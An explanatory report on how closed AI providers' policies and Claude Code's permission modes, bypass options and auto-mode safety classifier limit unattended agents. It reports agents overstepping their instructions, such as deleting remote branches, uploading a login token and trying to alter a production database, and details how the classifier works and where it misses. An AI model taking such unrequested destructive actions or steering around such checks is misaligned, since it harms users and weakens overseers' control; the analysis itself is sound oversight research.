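# Whether closed AI providers restrain reckless autonomous use of their models

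## What reckless autonomous use is and what a provider can control

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, searching the web or sending messages, and using the results to choose its next step. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the models behind many agents. They are closed providers, which means they keep the weights of their strongest models (the billions of numbers that make up a model) on their own servers, and customers can use those models only through an account. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's servers or permission.

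A closed provider runs every copy of its model, so it could in principle refuse to serve people who leave agents to act without supervision. Whether providers actually do this depends a good deal on how agents are built.

### How an agent works, and where

Anthropic defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The model itself only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that some of this text is a structured request, for example to run a command. Another program, called the harness, has to read the request and carry it out. The harness also gives the model its tools, keeps track of the conversation, and decides which actions need approval before they run. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for writing software.

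Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows one job through OpenAI's harness. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Codex sends this to the model, along with instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with a request to print the current file. Codex runs that command and sends the contents back, together with everything that came before. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a final message for the user. Its steps usually happen in these places:

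| Step | Where it usually happens | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes an action | The provider's servers | The provider |
| The harness checks whether the action needs approval | The user's machine | The user, by changing the settings or the harness |
| The action runs | The user's machine | The user |
| The result returns to the model | It travels from the user's machine to the provider's servers | The user's harness decides what to send, and the provider can inspect it |

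Anthropic runs web searches and some code on its own servers, and by October 2026 OpenAI was renting out hosted sandboxes, which are isolated computers where an agent can run commands. But according to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool requests on its platform still go to tools that customers define and run themselves. So the provider handles every action the model proposes, while the approval check usually happens on the customer's side.

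This limits what the provider can know. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company can follow a whole session in Claude Code, its own product. On its public API, which other people's programs use to call the model, it has no reliable way to link separate requests into one session. A person may also be reviewing the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The company could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered went through.

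Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool requests from the API. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound on the involvement Anthropic could detect. For at least a quarter of the requests, Anthropic could detect no human involvement, though a person may still have been involved.

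A provider can learn more from requests sent through its own harness. Codex puts a description of the user's sandbox into the prompt, with instructions on when to ask for permission, and adds a new message if the user changes these settings mid-conversation. OpenAI could therefore, in principle, tell from the request how much freedom the user has granted. A third-party harness doesn't have to send this information. Bolin also notes that some customers choose "zero data retention", under which OpenAI does not store their data. For those customers, OpenAI has to run any check while it is handling the request, because it will have little to review afterwards.

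### Carelessness, misuse and cost

Reckless autonomous use means letting an agent take consequential actions without adequate review or containment, though with no intent to cause harm. Review means that a person or a second system judges an action before it runs. Containment means a technical limit, such as a sandbox, on what the agent can reach. Either can be enough. An agent that rewrites files in a disposable copy of a project needs little review, but one with access to a company's live database needs a lot. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* makes a similar distinction between file edits, which the program can undo, and changes to remote databases or deployments, which it cannot.

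Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehavior by its agents. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote code repository. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to an overeager model taking initiative the user had not intended, so banning the user would make little sense. Having the agent ask before running the command might have helped, as might blocking its access to the database.

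Deliberate misuse requires different controls from reckless use. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a phishing attacker who uses AI to scan social media profiles, pick out employees of a large company, and write each of them a persuasive email. None of these tasks is malicious by itself, and the attacker has good reason to hide the overall plan from the model. A permission prompt wouldn't help, because the attacker would be the one answering it. The provider needs to detect the pattern and close the account.

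Some autonomous use is merely expensive. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits on its subscriptions, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Some customers were running Claude Code around the clock, and one had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan." Anthropic called such uses remarkable and said it wanted to enable them, but it objected to the cost. Customers who reached the limit could buy more usage at standard API rates, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*. Such a limit may reduce how long an unattended agent runs, but only if its owner is unwilling to pay for more usage.

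### The argument for control through access

Structured access is an arrangement in which a developer gives people a controlled way to use an AI system instead of releasing it openly (Shevlane, 2022, *Structured Access*). Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. It is meant to prevent harmful use, "whether intentional or unintentional", and to stop users from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. Preventing harmful use depends on keeping those restrictions in place, because someone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove a safeguard.

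Shevlane argues that this works much better when the model stays in the cloud. The developer can then monitor use, block people who break the rules, cap the number of queries, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be unsafe. After a public release, the developer can do none of this reliably, since it cannot recall the files and recipients can pass them on. His main example is GPT-3, for which OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, prohibited others, and judged the rest case by case.

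Applied to agents, the argument is roughly that the strongest models are available only through providers, so anyone who wants to use them must accept a provider's terms. That includes people who would never set up a sandbox or read a command before approving it. If the terms include real checks, those checks apply to even the least careful users, whether or not they asked for them. People who run downloaded weights don't have to accept such terms.

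Agents raise a difficulty that Shevlane's examples did not. GPT-3 returned text, so controlling access to the text meant controlling most of what the system did. An agent does harm when a command runs, typically on a computer that the provider does not control. Shevlane calls structured access for locally run AI systems "an uphill struggle", because it is hard to govern how people use software on their own machines. A harness is software on the user's own machine, so a provider may have firm control over the model but little over the approval step.

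Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defenses against misuse should not be in the model, because whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. In their phishing example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether the user is a marketer or a thief. The more effective defenses are where the attack arrives: email filters, browser protections, operating system security, and staff training. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. They prefer to spread defenses across society.

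For accidents, however, they assign the main responsibility to the companies that develop and deploy AI. They expect market forces to prevent many accidents, since poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business, and they think regulation should address the rest.

The phishing argument is about people who hide what they are doing, so it applies less to careless users. They hide nothing and have little reason to fight a sensible default, so even mild friction could be quite effective. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that training models to refuse can slow down "casual threat actors", and someone who is merely careless should be easier to slow down. But the problem of context remains, because deleting a test database is routine and deleting the real one is a disaster, yet the two requests can look the same to the provider. Anthropic ran into this problem in its own sample, where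 it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations.

The appeal to market forces also has a gap, because it works best when the business that deploys a careless agent pays for the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe races to the bottom on safety in industries where companies could push the costs onto others, and an agent that sends messages or changes shared systems can easily harm people outside the business that deployed it.

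### What a provider can do

A provider has roughly six means of restraint:

- Written policy: rules on what customers may do with the model.
- Product defaults: what the harness asks or blocks until the user changes the settings.
- Server-side safeguards: checks on the provider's own computers, which the customer cannot remove.
- Rate limits: caps on how much a customer can use in a given period.
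- Bans: the suspension or closure of a customer's account.
- Withdrawal: the removal of a model from the market.

These controls differ a lot in how well they reach careless users. A policy has no direct effect on an agent that is already running, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes its policies as one part of a broader set of safeguards. Defaults reach everyone who never opens the settings, but users can often change them, and some harnesses offer a bypass mode that skips almost every permission prompt. Server-side safeguards are harder to avoid. For example, in one of Claude Code's modes, Anthropic's servers scan the results of an agent's actions for suspicious content, such as hidden instructions in a web page.

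*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for restricting models after their release, lists some finer options. A developer could limit a model's autonomy, for instance by preventing it from setting itself new sub-goals in a loop or from executing tasks at all. The developer could also limit which tools the model can use. These options address recklessness most directly, but they would remove much of what customers pay for.

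The same paper describes an invented incident in which a network of agents steals trade secrets about computer chips. The AI provider learns of it from journalists and caps prompts per hour, exempting customers in safety-critical work. The cap stays in place for several months while the provider identifies the culprits, and it slows down careful customers as well.

Withdrawing a model entirely is an even blunter measure. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, but few people depended on either by then. *Deployment Corrections* warns that companies may hesitate to withdraw a model once many other products rely on it, partly because customers whose applications break may move to a competitor.

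### An early precedent

Auto-GPT, an open-source harness that attracted wide attention in the spring of 2023, showed that a provider may have little to do with the approval step. Normally the user typed "y" to authorize one command, or "y -N" to authorize the next N, according to Auto-GPT's instructions. A "continuous" mode, turned on with a single command-line option, removed these confirmations. The AutoGPT documentation warned that this mode was "potentially dangerous" and might carry out actions the user would not usually authorize. In April 2023 an anonymous user ran a modified copy called ChaosGPT in this mode and told it to destroy humanity. It ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official API, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. It accomplished little. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reported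 some web searches about nuclear weapons and two tweets from an account with 19 followers. The only obstacle Vice describes was a second AI agent, which would not help research weapons because it was focused on peace. Neither outlet reported any action by OpenAI.

OpenAI had by then given up one of the controls that Shevlane described. Developers once had to register their applications, but the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) shows that the company replaced this requirement with automated and manual monitoring on November 9, 2022. It expected the change to prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less friction. This monitoring can only catch what shows up in the requests, so it may miss that a program running on someone's laptop lacks a confirmation step.

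Four questions help to establish whether a provider restrained reckless use in a particular case:

1. What could the provider see? It may have had a whole session, a single request, or nothing until a journalist called.
2. Which rule applied? A ban on hacking does not obviously cover someone who let an agent loose on their own company's files.
3. What did the provider do, and how fast? An agent can delete a database in seconds, so a ban the following week protects only the next victim.
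4. Could the user step around it? Changing a setting may be enough, or switching to another harness or account. Some users can keep the harness and replace the model: Codex also works with open models on the user's own hardware, as InfoQ (2026) points out.

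## What the usage policies say about unattended agents

Most of the terms that customers have to accept are recent. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on November 12, 2026. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which add conditions for particular products, date from November 13, and its current usage policies date from November 20. Google last changed its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) on December 17, 2024.

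In these documents, none of the three companies forbids leaving an agent unattended. They mostly ban harmful uses and require human review of certain decisions about people. Anthropic and OpenAI also hold customers responsible for what their agents do. OpenAI goes further by requiring users to oversee some agents, but it's unclear which ones.

### What the companies ban outright

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ban many of the same things, including child sexual abuse material, fraud, spam, cyberattacks and attempts to get around their safeguards. Anthropic's and OpenAI's bans apply to everyone who uses their services, including businesses that build products on their models. Google's bans apply to the Google products that refer to its policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or sentence, even with a human reviewer.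 OpenAI allows law enforcement uses only after reviewing and approving them.

Anthropic's undated help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* applies the rules to agents. Customers may not use agents to track people without consent, imitate legitimate websites, overwhelm servers with traffic, rig online polls or install malware, among other things. Every example is a form of misuse, and the page has no advice on permission prompts, sandboxes or spending limits. Anthropic does call the list of examples non-exhaustive and promises to extend it.

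Some of these examples describe an act without mentioning a motive. One is running commands that attempt "privilege escalation", which means gaining more rights on a computer than its owner granted. An unattended agent might try this to finish its job, and the customer would then have broken the rule without meaning to. The bans can therefore apply to careless people, but only after the agent has acted.

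### Where a person has to review

Anthropic has the most detailed rules on human review. They cover what it calls high-risk recommendations in 11 areas: legal, medical, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, healthcare access, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone delivers it as advice or uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer must have the training or experience to judge the output, and a license if the law requires one. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved.

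Where the law permits, an insurer may let Claude pay a claim in full without human review, but a person must review a denial or a reduced payment. General information is also exempt, as are business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual.

The rules bind anyone who uses Claude for such a recommendation. This wording is broader than that of Anthropic's August 2025 *Usage policy update*, which applied the requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. But Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that Anthropic maintains the obligations themselves are unchanged.

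OpenAI's rule on high-stakes automation now covers more of what agents do. In October 2025, OpenAI prohibited automating high-stakes "decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. The version in force since November 2026 covers high-stakes "actions", which OpenAI defines to include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or other consequential interests. It lists 12 example areas, including financial activities, medicine and critical infrastructure. An agent that files a legal document or moves a large sum of money could now break the rule even if nobody would call that a decision.

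In high-risk domains such as employment, healthcare and finance, Google prohibits automated decisions that have "a material detrimental impact on individual rights" if made without human supervision. It doesn't define supervision, so a person who checks a sample of decisions each week might satisfy Google's wording, but not Anthropic's, which requires review before each recommendation takes effect.

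These rules protect people from having a machine turn down their loan or misread their symptoms without any human noticing. They don't cover most of what a personal or coding agent does.

### A test case: one agent, left on overnight

Suppose a hobbyist leaves an agent running overnight. The agent can send email from her account, pay with her card and change a code repository. She has turned off every confirmation prompt.

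If the agent runs on Claude, Anthropic's policy doesn't forbid this arrangement. One clause prohibits intentionally bypassing the guardrails in Anthropic's products, but its examples are jailbreaks, prompt injection and evading the sign-up or log-in process. It would be odd to apply it to a setting the harness itself offers. A separate clause, unrelated to supervision, prohibits services that route requests through consumer subscriptions, which could matter if she uses an outside harness. The human-review rules don't apply unless the agent gives someone advice or makes decisions in one of the 11 areas.

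The remaining clause, on agents, requires users to ensure that the agents they build or deploy comply with the policy, including in actions taken through tools, browsers and connected systems. Cornelißen writes that users can't excuse a violation by saying the agent did it by itself. But the clause only requires agents to follow the policy's other rules, and an agent that deletes its owner's only copy of a project breaks none of them.

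OpenAI's rules for unattended agents depend on the product. Its service terms have a section on "dots and related agentic features". Dots are personal agents that can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The section makes users responsible for "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting clear instructions and appropriate limits, and reviewing actions and communications.

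If the hobbyist uses a dot, she has quite possibly broken this rule before anything goes wrong, because an agent with a payment card, no spending limit and no reviewer doesn't seem to have appropriate oversight. She could reply that she reviews everything at breakfast, and OpenAI doesn't specify that review must come before the action. She could also argue that a small task needs little oversight. Nobody is likely to settle the question unless something goes wrong.

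If she uses Codex, it's unclear whether the duty applies. OpenAI does not define "related agentic features", and the section of the terms on Codex covers only the licenses of code it produces. If she connects an OpenAI model to someone else's harness through the API, her agent is even less clearly an OpenAI feature. The makers of such harnesses don't seem to need OpenAI's approval. Since November 2026 the company has required approval for platforms that give third parties direct access to its models, but not for applications merely because they have those models built in.

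Google's policy contains nothing that would stop her. It doesn't mention agents.

Now suppose the agent makes mistakes during the night. The result depends on what it does with each kind of access:

- **Email.** If it sends hundreds of unwanted messages, it probably violates all three companies' bans on spam. If it passes itself off as a human, it also breaks Anthropic's rules on deception. A few rude or wrong messages to her colleagues would probably violate nothing.
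- **The payment card.** If it buys the wrong thing with her own card, it breaks no ban. OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions might cover a transfer of her savings, but hardly the purchase of a cable. Under the terms for dots, she is responsible for the transaction, must monitor her accounts, and must promptly raise errors with the bank or payment provider.
- **The repository.** If it deletes her own work, none of the bans apply. If it gets into a repository that belongs to someone else and damages it, OpenAI's ban on the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property" would fit. Anthropic bans unauthorized access, and Google bans harm to others' services.

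OpenAI has also built a check on payments into a product. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a way for agents to pay without seeing the user's card details, with a security check for every purchase. At launch it was available only through dots, for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. The wallet would protect the sleeping hobbyist far more than the clause on oversight, since it applies whether or not she has read the terms. But it protects her only when the agent pays through it, and if she has pasted her card number into the agent's instructions, the agent may be able to pay without it.

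### Who answers for the result

Both Anthropic and OpenAI place responsibility on the customer. Anthropic's consumer terms, effective October 2025, make users responsible for "all activity under the account". Together with the clause on agents, this makes it hard for users to blame the model. Under OpenAI's terms for dots, which are more direct, the user decides what access, authority and instructions to give the agent, and is responsible for the actions it takes and the content it shares on the user's behalf. Google's policy does not address who is responsible, so any such responsibility would have to come from another agreement or from the law.

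| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Banned for all users | Banned for all users | Banned in products that refer to the policy |
| Human review | Required before advice or decisions about individuals in 11 areas take effect | Required for high-stakes actions in sensitive areas | "Human supervision" required for automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk domains |
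| Responsibility for an agent's actions | The user must ensure that they comply with the policy | The user, for dots and "related agentic features" | Not covered |
| Duty to contain an agent | Only for hardware that could injure people | "Appropriate limits" for dots and "related agentic features" | None |

This kind of responsibility mainly settles matters between the customer and the provider. If the hobbyist's agent wrecks a stranger's repository, the provider can close her account under its terms, but that won't restore the repository. The rule also gives her little reason to be careful beforehand unless she knows about it and expects the provider to notice if she breaks it.

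OpenAI attaches a financial consequence to carelessness in one case. It promises to cover certain customers, including those who use its API, if someone sues them because the model's output infringes intellectual property. A customer loses that protection if it "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features and restrictions, which gives companies with lawyers a real incentive to use them. But the promise covers only intellectual property claims, so it gives API customers no similar incentive to keep the confirmations that might stop an agent from deleting a database.

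### Should the rules be more specific?

One argument for broad wording is that most unattended runs are harmless. Very few of the tool requests in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible, though many showed no sign of human involvement. Requiring confirmation for every action would therefore forbid a lot of ordinary work, such as running tests overnight on a disposable copy of a project. Such a rule would also be hard to enforce, because the provider can see little of what happens on the customer's side. Under a standard such as OpenAI's "appropriate to the task", someone who gives an agent a credit card at least has to do more than someone who asks it to sort holiday photos. OpenAI also says it prefers light rules. It wants to maximize users' control over its tools, and writes that "we assume the very best of our users".

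A list of crimes doesn't help careless users recognize that their own behavior is risky. A hobbyist could read all of Anthropic's help page, correctly conclude that she isn't planning any of the crimes, and learn nothing about what to do before leaving an agent running overnight. Asking for "appropriate" oversight isn't much more helpful, because the people who most need the rule are the ones who misjudge what is appropriate.

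Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new, more specific controls for cases in which Claude autonomously takes physical actions. They apply when hardware acts on the model's outputs without human approval and could injure someone, for example by steering a vehicle, moving a robot arm or adjusting a drug dose. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The equipment or a separate controller must also enforce limits on things like speed, force and dose, whatever the model outputs. Household devices that stay within the manufacturer's built-in limits are exempt if the worst outcome is discomfort or inconvenience.

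This rule imposes a duty to contain a machine regardless of anyone's intentions, and it exempts the many uses that couldn't hurt anybody. A comparable rule for software might require a spending cap set by the card issuer, a repository that blocks deletion of its main branch, and a delay before email goes out to strangers. Anthropic has no such rule, even though a coding agent with access to a live database can do serious damage without moving any physical object.

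There are reasons to treat the two differently. Injuries are worse than lost files, and a company that connects Claude to an industrial press probably has engineers who read the documentation. But the objection that broad wording protects harmless uses is much weaker here, because a rule limited to agents that can spend money, contact strangers or change shared systems would not apply to the overnight test run.

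A specific rule would probably change the behavior of businesses more than that of hobbyists. Cornelißen points out that once the policy states a requirement explicitly, a company's customers or legal department can hold the company to it. A person at home has nobody to do this, so a rule would matter for her mainly if harness makers built their defaults around it or the provider enforced it.

### The licence of an open-weight model

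Open-weight models also come with terms, though these are often very short. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence. The licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the model if they keep the copyright notice with any copies, and it disclaims the developer's liability. It doesn't prohibit any uses or require human review.

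The hobbyist breaks no term of R1's licence by running her overnight agent on it, and she doesn't breach Anthropic's policy by using its model unless the agent does something prohibited. The law applies to her in both cases. Anthropic can also throttle, suspend or close her account if it suspects a violation, but she needs no account to run R1 from downloaded weights.

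## Claude Code's permission prompts and the options that skip them

Anthropic's written rules allow the hobbyist to run her agent unattended, so only the software can slow her down. In Claude Code, it does this mainly through the permission mode, a setting that determines which actions Claude can take without asking her. New interactive sessions now start by default in auto mode, where a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. But when Anthropic published those tests, a quarter of interactive sessions were starting in bypass mode, where Claude Code checks almost nothing.

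### The six modes

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes:

| Mode | What runs without asking | What Anthropic recommends it for |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Sensitive work |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands inside the project folder | Code the user is reviewing anyway |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands the classifier approves if auto mode is available | Exploring a project before changing it |
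| Auto | Everything the classifier doesn't block | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance; Claude Code refuses the rest | Automated scripts |
| Bypass | Almost everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines only |

Accept edits mode allows more than its name suggests, because the common file commands it approves include deletion. In June 2026 Anthropic made the mode slightly stricter by requiring the user's permission before Claude Code writes files that can run code, such as the scripts a terminal executes when it opens.

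Users can add their own rules on top of a mode. An allow rule lets a particular command run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command in every mode, including bypass. Companies can also impose a managed policy on their employees, for example to remove bypass mode. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, concludes that users can unset project instructions, permission rules and sandboxes, but not a managed policy. A hobbyist has no administrator, so she can change all of her settings.

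### From manual approval to auto mode

Claude Code used to start in manual mode. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of deployed agents, describes it as read-only by default, requiring explicit approval to edit files and run commands.

Anthropic launched auto mode on March 24, 2026, as a research preview for its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the existing default "purposefully conservative". It was safe, but users couldn't start a large task and walk away, because Claude kept stopping to ask for permission. Some developers had responded by skipping the checks, and Anthropic offered them auto mode as an option between the two. The mode reached the Pro plan in the week of May 18, according to Anthropic.

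Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, less than five months after the preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) had announced the change a week earlier and described the tests meant to justify it. A version released shortly after September 24 extended the default to interactive sessions on every plan and cloud provider, in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. Anthropic says sessions still start in manual mode for organizations that use its configuration for US health privacy law.

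Anthropic's advice on containment loosened over the same months. When auto mode launched, the company recommended using it in isolated environments. By September, its documentation listed no isolation requirement for hands-off work in auto mode and described a sandbox or container as an additional defense. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

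The new default mostly affects people who had never chosen a mode. Those who had saved a different mode keep it, though Claude Code shows those on the Pro, Max and Team plans a one-time offer to switch. Anyone who types the bypass option at each launch still gets bypass mode, because that option overrides the default.

Anthropic also removed a financial reason to avoid auto mode. The classifier uses extra tokens, the units of text that providers bill for. In August, Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max and Team subscribers for those tokens. On September 19, it moved the classifier's check for Enterprise and API customers to its own servers, and it doesn't charge them for the check either.

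### What still stops an action in bypass mode

Bypass mode takes a little effort to enter. The user has to enable it when she starts Claude Code, usually with an option called "dangerously skip permissions". The first time, a dialog asks her to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks, and Claude Code saves her answer. A project's settings can't turn the mode on, so a downloaded repository can't use them to switch off its user's checks. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start in bypass mode with full administrator rights unless it detects a sandbox.

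Once the mode is on, a few things still cause a prompt or a refusal:

- deny and ask rules that the user or her company has written
- outside tools that her company has set to require approval, and tools that need an answer from her anyway
- deletion commands aimed at "critical paths", such as the whole disk, her home folder or the folder Claude is working in
- some messages between her sessions
- reading files outside the project, if she has turned on a setting that blocks this

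Most of these work only if somebody has set them up. A hobbyist who has written no rules has mainly the deletion check, which Anthropic warns can miss some commands and doesn't replace a sandbox. When the check catches a command in a terminal session, Claude Code asks for approval and denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further deletions of this kind immediately.

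Users of newer versions can let even these deletions run without a prompt by setting a launch variable whose name contains the words "even more dangerously skip permissions". Anthropic tells users to set it only in an isolated environment whose contents they can do without. For bypass mode as a whole, it similarly recommends containers or virtual machines without internet access. But this is only advice, and bypass mode also works from an ordinary account on an ordinary laptop.

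### Runs with nobody at the keyboard

Developers often start Claude Code from a script, where nobody can answer a permission prompt. These runs start in manual mode unless the developer selects another mode. In manual mode, Claude Code denies any action in these runs that needs approval, unless the developer has allowed it in advance or delegated the decision to another program. The default is therefore stricter for unattended runs than for attended ones.

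A run that can do little more than read files is not very useful, so developers have good reason to loosen its permissions. For automated tests, Anthropic suggests "don't ask" mode with an exact list of approved commands. For fully unattended work, it suggests bypass mode and says a container or similar isolation is required. No warning dialog appears in an unattended bypass run.

The hobbyist's overnight agent probably wouldn't run under the strict default. Claude Code treats an ordinary terminal session as interactive, even if she leaves it open while she sleeps, and starts it in auto mode.

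### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, each action goes through a fixed sequence:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. It ignores allow rules that are broad enough to permit almost anything, such as a rule approving every Python command.
2. It approves actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder. Exceptions include protected files, such as the records of the version control system Git, and the first time Claude reads a file outside the project.
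3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) and requests to outside services.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode resumes when she approves the action in the prompt.

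The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the actions Claude has requested. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the company withholds the contents of files and web pages because these could contain hostile instructions. The company also withholds Claude's explanations so that Claude can't argue the classifier into approving something.

The branch deletion in Anthropic's incident log illustrates these steps. A user had asked the agent to clean up old branches. Claude Code would normally let the agent list the branches, since that only reads data. Deleting them from the remote server would go to the classifier, which should block it because the deletion is irreversible and the user's vague request may have covered only the copies on her own machine. She could then clear the block by naming the deletion and the specific branches, but a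 general remark that deleting is fine would not be enough.

Anthropic's default list of actions to block includes production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage, and destroying files that existed before the session. It also includes launching another agent that runs with neither human approval nor a sandbox, for instance with Claude Code's own bypass option. So Anthropic treats reckless autonomous use as dangerous enough to stop Claude from starting it unasked, but still lets any user choose it.

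The design trades off missed dangers against false alarms. The classifier that Anthropic described in March has two stages: a quick yes-or-no filter that blocks when in doubt, then slower reasoning about whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked only 0.4%. But adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions.

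In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as permitted by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is a substantial improvement for someone who otherwise skips all checks, but arguably worse for someone who carefully reviews every action.

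Auto mode is partly a product default and increasingly a server-side safeguard. Since September, Anthropic's servers have typically reviewed actions within the same request in which the model proposes them. If the review produces no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. The user can still leave auto mode with a keyboard shortcut.

Anthropic has also changed how Claude Code handles repeated blocks when nobody is there to take over. In March, they ended the run. Now the blocked actions still don't run, but Claude keeps working. Long jobs are less likely to be cut short, but an agent can now repeatedly attempt something dangerous without ending the run.

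### What people do with the prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures, up from the 93% it reported in March. Most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are clearly capable of refusing. But people can dislike a plan for reasons that don't apply to a routine command.

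Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that:

- 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode
- 62% of users have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands
- 49.5% of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, many of them broad enough to permit almost anything

The 62% combines two different choices, so it doesn't show how many people skip every check. The 25% is more informative. Calculating it requires data on the mode in which many sessions start, so Anthropic can at least partly see this form of recklessness. The company's main response was to offer a more attractive default instead of restricting those users.

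There is a reasonable case for this response. Bypass mode in a disposable container isn't reckless, and users who lost the option might move to another harness. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode to end the permission fatigue that was pushing its engineers toward skipping the checks entirely. But judging how reckless bypass sessions are requires knowing how many run in a container, and Anthropic hasn't published that number.

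Independent research also finds that people often approve actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, 79% of whom used Claude Code. About 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%, and the difference from the other developers was not statistically significant.

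Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample wasn't representative, and the developers were describing their own behavior.

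The prompts are partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user let actions run without approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver.

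### Testing people against the classifier

Anthropic's main evidence for the new default is a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

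The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that auto mode had allowed, so human review would have added very little to the classifier. Together, they would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through.

Testers also became less attentive as they worked, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This matters for unattended agents because long tasks produce the most prompts.

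The setting was artificial, and it's hard to say which way this distorts the result. Testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer working on her company's database. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, so they should have been easier to catch. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for this study. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% has to be read together with error rates measured elsewhere, such as the 0.4% on employees' actions in March.

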